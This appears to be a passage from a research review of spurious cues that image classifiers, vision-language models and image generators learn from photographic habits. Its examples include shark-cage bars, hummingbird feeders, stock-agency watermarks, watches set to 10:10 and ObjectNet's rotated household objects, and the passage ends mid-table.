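Boreiko and colleagues also applied their method to sharks. In one example, they started with a photograph of a coral reef. When they asked for a "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when they asked for a "white shark", they got a grid of bars and no shark. Grids appeared very often when the target was the white shark, but not when it was the tiger shark or the hammerhead. They found parts of diving cages in many of the white shark training photographs, though they do not give a count.

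The search had the same budget for the tiger shark, and there it did draw a shark, so the difference has to come from what the network had learned about the two classes. A few thin bars use less of the budget than a large grey body, which could favour bars even if the network gave more weight to the shark, but that would apply equally to both classes.

This comes closer than the tench result to testing the cue alone, because the bars appear without a shark. But the pictures are artificial and come from the less accurate robust network. The only find that Boreiko and colleagues checked on ordinary classifiers was a different one, a watermark that raises the score for Granny Smith apples. They did not test real photographs of empty cages.

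The method needs no photographs of the class being studied. For example, an image of a reef was enough to reveal the shark cage. But someone has to generate pictures for each class, look at them and notice anything odd.

### Searching all 1,000 classes

Neuhaus and colleagues, from the same university in Tübingen, tried to do this for every class in ImageNet. They split each class's logit into components and generated a picture for each promising component. People inspected the pictures, and the team then looked for real photographs that contain the cue without the object.

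The starting point is the logit as a sum of features times weights. Let ψ_k(x) be the list of the separate terms in that sum, w_kj φ_j(x), one for each of the network's 2,048 features. Averaging these lists over all training pictures of class k gives ψ̄_k, the profile of a typical picture. Individual pictures depart from the average, and they tend to do so in groups. In the hummingbird photographs that show a feeder, for example, all the features that respond to parts of a feeder go up together. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find such joint movements. It returns a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to one another and ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. The contribution of component l to the logit is then

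$$a_{k,l}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big[\psi_{k,j}(x) - \bar{\psi}_{k,j}\big]\Big)$$

where j runs over the 2,048 features. The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the average in direction v_l, and the first converts that distance into logit points. The contributions add up to the full logit:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l} a_{k,l}(x)$$

The constant c_k is the average logit of the class's own training pictures, and it is the same whatever picture the network receives.

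For example, suppose that three quarters of the imaginary tench classifier's training pictures show fingers. The fish's body adds 3 points in every picture, and fingers add 1.5 on average, so the constant part is 4.5. The fingers make up the only component that varies. Its value is +0.5 for a fish in somebody's hands and −1.5 for a fish in the water, and adding the constant part gives the earlier scores of 5 and 3. A photograph of bare hands also gets +0.5 on this component, so it is possible to look for the cue in pictures of other things.

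A real network has too many components to inspect. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variation and generated a picture for each. They began with a plain grey image and changed it step by step to make the component as large as possible, within a fixed limit. As with the counterfactuals, this requires a robust network, because an ordinary one would produce only noise. Starting from grey matters because a real photograph might already contain the cue or the object. They then measured how confidently the network assigned each picture to the class and kept the ten with the highest confidence. The search had not directly maximized this confidence. If a picture showed a feeder with no bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was probably a harmful cue.

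A machine-learning researcher went through the ten components of every class, with the generated picture, the five training pictures that scored highest on the component, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. A component counted as spurious if

1. the generated picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class,
2. all five training pictures contained that thing, and
3. the heatmaps pointed mostly away from the object.

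Reviewing all of ImageNet took about 13 hours, at about 45 seconds per class. The first researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second researcher checked them and removed the ones the two disagreed on, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

One of them was the hummingbird feeder. It is visible in about 15% of the training pictures for the hummingbird class, and another 15% show part of one. Hummingbird feeders appear in no other class in ImageNet's training set, so they perfectly predict the class even though most hummingbird pictures don't show one.

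### Photographs with the cue and no object

Neuhaus and colleagues also searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million web photographs, so that they would not rely on generated pictures alone. They sorted the photographs by the value of a class's spurious component and looked at the top 625 that the robust network assigned to that class. They kept a photograph only if it did not show the object and three ordinary classifiers also misclassified it. For the classes they illustrate, this left between 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", whose cue was graffiti. The cue for "koala" was eucalyptus and similar plants.

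Many of the 77 hummingbird pictures showed red flowers and no feeder. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, and feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so one component seems to cover both flowers and feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues searched Flickr for more feeders, and some of the photographs they found show bees sitting on the feeder. All four classifiers labeled these photographs "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

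For a larger test, they built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet from 100 spurious features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign it to the object's class anyway. The dataset's classes include tench and great white shark, so it provides the cue-only test on real photographs that earlier work on these fish lacked. However, each set of photographs is based on a single component, which need not be the hand or the cage. Together with Plumb and colleagues' result, this suggests that classifiers can recognise a tench without an angler and can also label photographs as tench when they contain none.

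Neuhaus and colleagues score a new classifier by the probability that it is more confident on a randomly chosen genuine test picture of the class than on a randomly chosen picture from the 75 that show only the cue. A classifier that ignores the cue should get close to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust network scored 0.630. Among ordinary networks trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803, which means it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, and VOLO-D5 scored 0.882.

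These scores describe hard cases, since the collection includes only photographs that classifiers had already failed on. The robust network's own component did the initial sorting, which partly explains why that network does worst. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all feeder photographs a classifier would get wrong. But the errors are not peculiar to one network, since classifiers of quite different designs make them on the same pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the cause lies mainly in the training set. They also used the components for a repair, SpuFix, and tested whether larger training sets help.

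### What Salient ImageNet found and missed

*Salient ImageNet* had tried an earlier version of this search, using single features instead of the components Neuhaus and colleagues used. It covered 232 classes, chosen mainly because classifiers did especially well or badly on them. For each class, it kept the five features that contributed most to the logit on average, calculated as each feature's average value times its weight. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at the five pictures that activated a feature most strongly, along with a heatmap and an exaggerated version of each, and decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background.

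They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, spread over 93 classes. Fingers appeared again, this time for "Band Aid", which people tend to photograph on a finger. All five features were spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes. A later version that covered all of ImageNet found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found.

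*Salient ImageNet* reports the larger number because its standard is looser. It counts a feature as spurious if it lies mostly outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues also require signs that the cue alone would make a network predict the class. But *Salient ImageNet*'s method, which examines single features, also missed some strong cues, including the hummingbird's feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the koala's plants. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that the robust network used in *Salient ImageNet* responds to all three.

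Averaging helps explain the gap. Suppose a feeder adds 2 points to the logit whenever it appears, and it appears in 15% of pictures. On average it adds only 0.3 points, so it ranks below almost any feature of the bird itself. But its contribution switches between 0 and 2 from picture to picture, so a method that measures variation will detect it. Another problem, according to Neuhaus and colleagues, is that the top five features of a class often respond to much the same pictures, whereas components are at right angles to one another and so tend to pick out different groups.

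*Salient ImageNet* also measured how much the cues matter by adding visual noise to one region at a time. For each feature, it took the 65 training pictures in which the feature was strongest and compared how much accuracy fell when noise covered a cue and when it covered part of the object. In the most striking case, the drake (a male duck), a standard network recognised 95.4% of the clean pictures. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when noise covered cues such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered parts of the bird such as the head. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the cues as from noise on the objects.

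The noise test is a form of cue-absent test, since the duck stays in the picture while the water deteriorates. Its result for the drake is worse than the one Plumb and colleagues' photographs gave for the tench, but the two are hard to compare because the noise test uses the pictures richest in the cue and damages the water without removing it. It also doesn't show whether water without a duck would produce the answer "drake", the objection that led Neuhaus and colleagues to collect real photographs.

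### Models that answer questions about pictures

All these classifiers were limited to a fixed list of 1,000 names, and most were trained on ImageNet alone. Vision-language models are trained on far more pictures, and a user can ask them whether a photograph contains a tench. Hosseini and colleagues included the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet in their SpurLens tests of such models. For these classes, they compared the 50 ImageNet pictures in which a cue was clearest with the 50 in which it was weakest or absent. An object detector chose the pictures, and people who checked a sample of its choices on ImageNet agreed with 90% of them.

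The models differed in which cue most helped them recognise each of the three animals. The numbers are the percentage points of accuracy that a model lost without the cue.

| Model | Tench | Great white shark | Hummingbird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | net, 10.0 | boat, 7.3 | sky, 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | dock, 8.7 | ocean, 10.7 | sky, 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | reeds, 22.0 | fish, 18.7 | sky, 4.0 |
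| LLaVA 1.6 | fishing rod, 18.0 | fish, 20.7 | feeder, 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | reeds, 5.3 | fish, 14.0 | sky, 2.0 |

For the tench, three of the five models depended most on angling surroundings (a net, a dock or a rod) and the other two on reeds. None depended most on hands, though a cue could appear here only if GPT-4 had proposed it. The net is itself a cue for at least Qwen2-VL, which complicates Plumb and colleagues' experiment because it used fish in nets as examples of tench without the usual cue.

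The smaller losses may be due to chance. Each accuracy figure rests on 150 answers, from 50 pictures and three wordings of the question, so a loss of 2 points is only three answers. Each entry is also the largest of up to 32 candidates, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too high. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and found that the effects are real overall, but that doesn't establish that a particular small effect, such as that of the sky behind the hummingbird, is real. The losses of around 20 points for the tench and the shark are much harder to attribute to chance.

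The hummingbird looks almost free of cues in this table only because the table reports a cue-absent test. In the cue-only test, flower petals alone often led LLaVA to report a hummingbird. This matches the red flowers Neuhaus and colleagues found in OpenImages, though the models and the methods of choosing cues were quite different. Feeders also had an effect. When Hosseini and colleagues asked LLaVA about birds in general, using everyday COCO photographs of other animals, a feeder raised its false "yes" answers by 18.3 points.

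Across the 100 classes, all five models were less accurate when the strongest cue was missing, and they were more likely to report an absent object when the cue was present. Both effects were larger in Qwen 3.5 than in the older Qwen2-VL. Without the cue, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.3% for Qwen 3.5 and from 98.4% to 91.7% for Qwen2-VL. When the object was absent, the cue raised false "yes" answers from 1.9% to 18.8% for Qwen 3.5 and from 0.5% to 12.1% for Qwen2-VL.

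Hosseini and colleagues also tested a GPT-5 model on the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, a dataset of classes with strong cues. The model lost 13.3 points on dog sleds without snow and 22.7 points on the gymnast's horizontal bar without a foam pit. GPT-4o-mini's largest losses on the same two classes were 14.7 and 10.7 points, so the later model was not clearly better.

To find out where the dependence arises, Hosseini and colleagues tested the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output to recognise the Hard ImageNet classes. These lost about 6 points on average without the cue, much the same as the full Qwen2-VL model. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself is biased. But the classifiers learned from photographs with the same habits in them, so they could have learned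 to rely on the cues even if the encoder was neutral. The result shows that the encoder preserves information about the cue, as any good description of a picture would.

Warning the models did not solve the problem either. In a test on Spurious ImageNet, Hosseini and colleagues told three models which cue was most misleading for each class. Qwen2-VL's false "yes" answers on pictures with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition of objects that appeared without their cue in Hard ImageNet also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. LLaVA's false answers fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, and Llama's hardly changed, from 11.0% to 10.3%.

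## Stock and product photography: watermarks and clocks at 10:10

Commercial photographers follow a few conventions to help sell things. A stock agency, which sells licences to use photographs, stamps its name across the free previews so that nobody uses them without paying. A shop shows a kettle alone on a white background so that buyers look at the kettle. Watchmakers set the hands near 10:10 before photographing a watch. These photographs usually appear on web pages that name the product, so people building datasets can easily find them with search engines.

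A photographic habit helps a classifier identify a class only if the habit is more common in some classes than in others. A white background seldom helps, because sellers use it for kettles and shoes alike. A watermark can help if one agency or trade supplied many of the pictures in a class. The position of the watch hands matters most for text-to-image models, because they have to draw the hands in some position.

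### Watermarks on apples and cartons

Boreiko and colleagues altered photographs until a classifier labeled them as Granny Smith apples. Marks that looked like lettering kept appearing in the altered photographs, so the team checked the class's 1,300 training pictures by hand. They found watermarks on 90 pictures, 53 of which had the mark of one agency, iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarks, but only this one seems to have so many from a single agency.

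They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures and ran three classifiers again. In one example, the watermark changed a classifier's label for a photograph of a bell pepper to "Granny Smith", with 65% confidence. The table gives the percentages before and after. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of real Granny Smiths that the classifier finds.

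| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, Granny Smith | Recall, Granny Smith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

These percentages fit a test set with 30 pictures per class. If that is right, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 28 of the 30 Granny Smiths without the watermark and mislabelled 3 other pictures as Granny Smiths. With the watermark, it recognised 25 and mislabelled 22 other pictures. Precision fell mainly because of these false positives, the kind of error that fails a cue-only test. But the 22 came from almost 30,000 pictures without a Granny Smith, so the watermark rarely outweighs everything else in the photograph. Most of the fall in overall accuracy has another cause, and Boreiko and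 colleagues point out that the watermark contains lines like those of a bow, a safety pin or a reel.

EfficientNet-B7 also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Boreiko and colleagues take the model's mistakes as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks. They may be right, but the model also trained on ImageNet and could have learned to use the watermarks there.

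A stronger watermark cue affects the class "carton". As Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report, many of the carton photographs in ImageNet's training set have Chinese lettering across the middle with the name of a carton factory or of somebody to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set do. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those, compared with 76% for all classes, so ImageNet's own validation set contained a cue-absent test by accident. (Cartons may also just be hard to recognise.)

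To test the lettering directly, Li and colleagues printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in transparent type, across every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" over all pictures rose from 0.07% to 7.6%. This rise is much smaller than the 26.7-point loss in overall accuracy, so "carton" probably replaced only some of the lost correct answers. Part of the loss may have occurred because the lettering covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

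The same test gave a different result for CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to their captions. Adding the lettering raised the accuracy of three versions of CLIP on cartons by 12 to 16 points, but raised the average probability of "carton" over all pictures by at most 0.03 points. So the lettering helps CLIP when the picture contains a box but has almost no effect by itself. Two of these versions were trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures, and Li and colleagues also found sellers' watermarks on carton photographs there.

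Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other classes that respond to watermarks. They stamped seven random characters on each of 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how reliably this raised each class's score in 20 networks, testing Chinese characters, Latin characters, Hindi characters and digits separately. Latin characters, Hindi characters and digits mostly raised the scores of things that do carry text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a much stronger effect and raised the scores of "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, the most affected network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters.

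This test detects weaker effects than the carton test does, because a score can rise without changing the answer. The likely source is sellers' watermarks, since monitors, brooms, aprons and safes are goods that somebody might advertise with contact details on the picture. To confirm that, someone would have to count the watermarks in each class, as Boreiko and colleagues did for the apple.

### The source tag on the horses

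The best-known cue of this kind comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small line of text near the edge naming the photograph's source. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers trained on this dataset. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that statistically summarises many small patches of a picture. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on other pictures. Both were very accurate on the test set.

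Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels. For a horse picture, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's classification from "car" to "horse". The test set could not reveal this reliance on the tag because its horse pictures carried the tag too.

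Cutting out the tag hardly affected the deep network. Both models had learned from the same horse photographs, so the tag's presence in the data did not by itself determine whether a model would rely on it. The Fisher vector model had neither the deep network's design nor its earlier training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the deep network less reliant on the tag.

Looking at heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a whole dataset, so the team also wrote a program that sorts them into groups. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures it found four:

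- a horse with its rider
- a source tag on an upright picture
- a source tag on a wide picture
- hurdles and other things found around riding

The program also exposed a cue that the deep network did use, which was the border the software had added to make pictures square. On aeroplane photographs these borders were mostly plain blue from the sky, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by them.

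These experiments all change a picture after training and check whether the answer changes. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes an experiment that also changes the training data. To recreate the horse problem, the researchers added watermarks to 10% of ImageNet's pictures of mares and trained a classifier to tell mares from zebras. For one picture, altering only the watermark changed the answer from "horse" to "zebra". Because the researchers had added the watermarks themselves, they knew where the classifier had learned to use them, which nobody knows for certain about the clocks.

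### Why watches show 10:10

At 10:10, the hour hand points 55 degrees to the left of the 12 and the minute hand 60 degrees to the right. The hands are almost mirror images, and they leave the maker's name below the 12 uncovered. At 8:20 the hands point down, but they are nearly as symmetrical and also leave the name uncovered. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) note in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* that advertisements of the 1920s and 1930s almost always showed 8:20. The trade has favoured 10:10 since the 1950s. One popular explanation is that 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown.

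To test this, Karim and colleagues photographed 20 watches at 10:10, at 8:20 and at 11:30, a time they treated as neutral. Forty-six people looked at all 60 pictures in random order. For each picture, they chose one of five cartoon figures, from unhappy to happy, to show how the watch made them feel, and then rated how likely they were to buy it from −10 to +10. The watches gave them more pleasure at 10:10 than at either other time, and the effect was stronger for women. On average, people did not want to buy any of the watches, but they were less reluctant when the watches showed 10:10 than when they showed 11:30. The difference from 8:20 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). When asked afterwards, nobody said they had noticed that the watches showed only three times.

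In a second experiment, 23 other people compared the watches with drawings of faces. They agreed strongly that 10:10 resembles a smiling face and 8:20 a sad one.

The two results together only partly support the smile theory. If people respond to a face in the dial, the sad face at 8:20 should have lowered their ratings, but they liked watches set to 8:20 as much as watches set to 11:30. Karim and colleagues mention that people may instead prefer lines that point up. Familiarity could also matter, since the participants had grown up with decades of advertisements showing 10:10. Which explanation is right makes no difference to a model trained on such photographs, as long as photographers keep setting watches to 10:10.

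### Asking 52 image generators for the time

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured how strongly image generators favour the pose. In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 text-to-image models on the platform Magnific for pictures of three identical clocks in a row. They were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The description of the clocks stayed the same throughout, and only the part about the time changed:

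- **No time.** The request did not mention a time.
- **Digits.** The request gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds.
- **Words.** The request described where each hand should point relative to the numerals, such as exactly at the 7.
- **Drawing.** The request used the same words and came with a simple diagram of three dials with the hands in the right places.

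All 52 models received the request without a time. The 20 that Cazzaniga classed as current also received the other requests, except that two could not accept the diagram.

Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read every picture without being given the generator's name, the request or the purpose of the study. They reported the position of each hand, and a script used the positions to score the clock. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within 5 minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. It counted as 10:10 if it showed a time between about 10:06 and 10:14. A clock set at random would fall in that range about 1% of the time. The two models agreed on 96.0% of the dials in the main study. A third AI model helped settle most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the rest.

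When no time was requested, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. The figure was 62% for the 32 older models and 69% for the 20 current ones, so the default does not seem to be becoming less common. The next table covers the current models.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time | – | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 30% | 18% |
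| Words and drawing | 75% | 2% |

Describing the hands in words worked no better than giving the time in digits, but the drawing helped. On the 18 models that accept a drawing, 38% of pictures were fully correct with digits and 75% with the drawing. Cazzaniga repeated the experiment with 12 of the models on a second platform, Higgsfield, and got similar results, with 54% for digits and 81% for the drawing. Some models also copied the drawing's flat look, so part of the gain may come from producing a simpler clock.

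The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone on both platforms. The table below shows these and other patterns on Magnific.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was requested (of 27) | Pictures fully correct with digits (of 9) | Pictures fully correct with the drawing (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 |
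| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

A model can have a strong default toward 10:10 and still follow instructions. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but drew the right time when the prompt included one. Ideogram 4.5 had a weak default, yet none of its pictures were fully right when the prompt gave the time in digits. MAI Image 2.5 and Flux.2 Max drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a time in words.

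A clock can therefore be wrong because the model tends towards 10:10 or because it has difficulty turning a written time into two angles. Across the current models, 309 of the 540 clocks requested in digits were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10, so the default doesn't account for most of the errors. Six pictures from an earlier pilot showed both problems at once, with the requested time written on the dial, for instance in the date window, and the hands still at 10:10.

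An AI reader might be biased toward reading clocks as 10:10, which would make the default look stronger than it is. Cazzaniga reduced this risk by asking for hand positions, but nobody has checked a random sample of the dials on which the two readers agreed. But a large bias seems unlikely, because the same readers reported the requested times for 83% of the clocks made with the drawing.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad et al., 2026) reports the same default in images generated from requests for many different times. The most common readable time was 10:10 for each of the following models.

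| Model | Pictures generated | Share of readable clocks at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |

These shares can't be compared directly with Cazzaniga's, because the prompts, model versions and methods of reading the clocks differ. But two groups working separately found the same most common time, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to explain it.

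Clocks may not be the only objects with such a default. Cazzaniga mentions the full wine glass as another well-known example but gives no measurements. Güzelant and colleagues measured how well generators draw part of a round object, such as 40% of a pizza. Four pretrained models came within a tenth of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, and the fraction they drew had almost no correlation with the fraction requested. They often drew the whole object or an ordinary slice. People tend to photograph pizza that way, but the link to the training photographs is again a guess.

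### Does the habit affect clock reading?

Models that answer questions about pictures learn from many of the same web photographs, so they might also tend to answer "10:10". In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on clocks stuck at fixed times makes models worse at reading other clocks. They collected 12,483 real photographs of clocks and labelled the times by hand. On the test photographs, Llama 3.2 read 1.4% of the clocks correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, read 6.0%. After training on the new collection and on pairs of right and wrong answers, Llama reached 46.2%.

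That improvement doesn't show how much harm the bias toward 10:10 had done, because the new training also gave the model thousands of labelled examples of a task it could barely do. Choi and colleagues found that their photographs worked better as training data than two sets of synthetic clocks, but the photographs differ from the synthetic clocks in lighting, angle and background as well as in the times shown. A direct test would compare how often a model's wrong answers are "10:10" with how often the test clocks show that time.

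Llama 3.2 is also an old model. Güzelant and colleagues used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock-reading network to read their generated clocks. On pictures from their own improved generator, GPT-5.6 read the requested time in 71.8% of pictures, Claude Opus 5 in 63.1% and the specialised network in 77.7%. All three saw the same pictures, so they must have disagreed about some of them, which suggests that general models still don't read clocks reliably.

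### What would trace the default to the photographs

Generators may have learned the 10:10 default from advertisements. Cazzaniga calls this explanation plausible but says that the study does not test it. The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who collected pictures of clocks from ImageNet, COCO, the web collection CC12M and several other sources. They found that 10:10 was over-represented, attributed this to stock photographs and product advertisements, and kept only some of those pictures. The habit is therefore present in widely used datasets, but their description of the collection does not say how many pictures showed 10:10.

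Someone could count how often clocks show 10:10 by reading the times in a random sample of clock photographs from a large training set. Counting wristwatches and wall clocks separately would help, because advertisers care most about watches. If advertising is the cause, the default should be strongest where the share of 10:10 is highest. Cazzaniga's results are weak evidence for this. The current models got 28% of wristwatch pictures and 42% of wall-clock pictures fully right from digits, but with only about 60 pictures of each, the gap could be due to chance.

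Even a good count would show only a correlation. Developers often tune generators on people's ratings of the generated pictures, and Karim and colleagues found that people like watches better when they are set to 10:10. Raters might therefore have strengthened the default without anyone noticing the time, since the participants in that experiment didn't notice it either.

One existing experiment comes near to a causal test. Güzelant and colleagues continued the training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 clock pictures in which 10:10 was rarer than the average time. When the request gave the time as text, fewer than 1% of the resulting clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the target, about the same as before. They then gave the model the angles of the hands directly. For h hours and m minutes, these are

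$$\theta_h = 2\pi\,\frac{(h \bmod 12) + m/60}{12}, \qquad \theta_m = 2\pi\,\frac{m}{60}$$

The model receives each angle as the pair (sin θ, cos θ), so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are treated as close together. With this input and some extra training to distinguish the two hands, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the reader.

The experiment shows that a balanced set of clocks, added late and on its own, doesn't teach this model to follow a written time. This doesn't rule out the photographs as the source of the preference for 10:10, because a model could stop favouring 10:10 and still draw the wrong time, leaving its accuracy unchanged. The extra training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, in a model that had already learned from a very large number of web pictures.

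A proper test would resemble the experiment with watermarks planted on the mares. Researchers would train two generators from scratch on the same pictures, except that the clocks in one set would be reset to random times. They would then ask both generators for a clock without giving a time. If the photographs cause the default, only the generator trained on the original photographs should favour 10:10. Training a third generator on a copy with every advertised watch set to 8:20 would be more convincing, because its default should move to 8:20. Testing the models before and after any tuning on people's ratings would show how much the raters add to the effect.

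## Viewpoint, setting and the camera itself

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front or slightly to one side, in the middle of the picture and in a room where chairs belong. Few of them plan this, unlike the watchmakers who set watches to 10:10 for photographs. Most of these habits also apply to nearly every class, unlike the feeder in hummingbird photos, so an upright pose does as little to tell classes apart as a shop's white background. A model trained on these photos can still have trouble in a cue-absent test, when the chair is lying on its side.

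Rooms are more like feeders, since kettles tend to be in kitchens and pillows in bedrooms. Even the camera can become a cue if people photograph one class mostly with one device.

### Photographing household objects on instruction

To remove these habits from a test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. For each picture, software picked a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 object rotations for the worker to use.

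1. The worker chose an object they owned from ten options. The software offered rarer objects more often, so that common ones wouldn't fill the dataset.
2. The worker's phone showed a rectangular block with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the block from its normal pose to the requested one.
3. The worker took the object to the right room and lined it up with the block, which the phone now drew over the camera view.
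4. After taking the picture, the worker confirmed that it showed the right object and was not too blurry.

Barbu and colleagues described nearly all the objects only in words, because example pictures might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects. Workers could get within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation. Some propped the object up and others held it, so hands appear in these photographs too.

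Workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object with about 160 pictures each. The pictures came from 5,982 workers, and many of the rejected ones reflected the workers' habits. In 23% of rejections, a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Another 20% came from workplaces that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, where the same backgrounds would have recurred.

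ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its pictures to tune a model. Each picture has a one-pixel red border so that developers can find copies in their training data.

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on ObjectNet's pictures of the 113 classes that the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of those classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the ObjectNet pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

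### Rotation, room or framing?

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three things they varied: rotation, camera angle and room. They report a gap between the best and worst setting of about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for camera angle and room. But they ranked the settings within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the setting makes no difference, because one room will always come out best by luck. I estimate that with only about 40 pictures per room in each class and 29% accuracy, chance alone would put the best room 10 to 15 points ahead of the worst, so the reported gap is weak evidence that rooms matter.

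They also tested whether the classifiers only needed to get used to this kind of photograph. In a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on its pictures. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. Earlier research on 11 other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points from eight per class. The comparison is loose because ResNet-152 had already learned these classes from ImageNet, but a few examples clearly didn't solve the problem.

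Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, raised a different objection, that classifiers designed to name one object had been given whole scenes with several. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes. Six classifiers were 20 to 30 points more accurate on the boxes alone than on the whole pictures. In one comparison, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

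The gain over Barbu and colleagues' published results was only about 10 points, because Borji's software did worse than theirs on whole pictures. Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain even in the best case. Framing therefore explains part of the drop. Cropping makes the pictures more like typical ImageNet ones, but it both removes the surrounding objects and enlarges the labelled object, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

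### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The best models no longer show this drop. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives scores for two families of models that learned by matching pictures to captions. These models recognise a class from its name, without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Size of the image encoder (parameters) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% |
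| SigLIP 2, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% |
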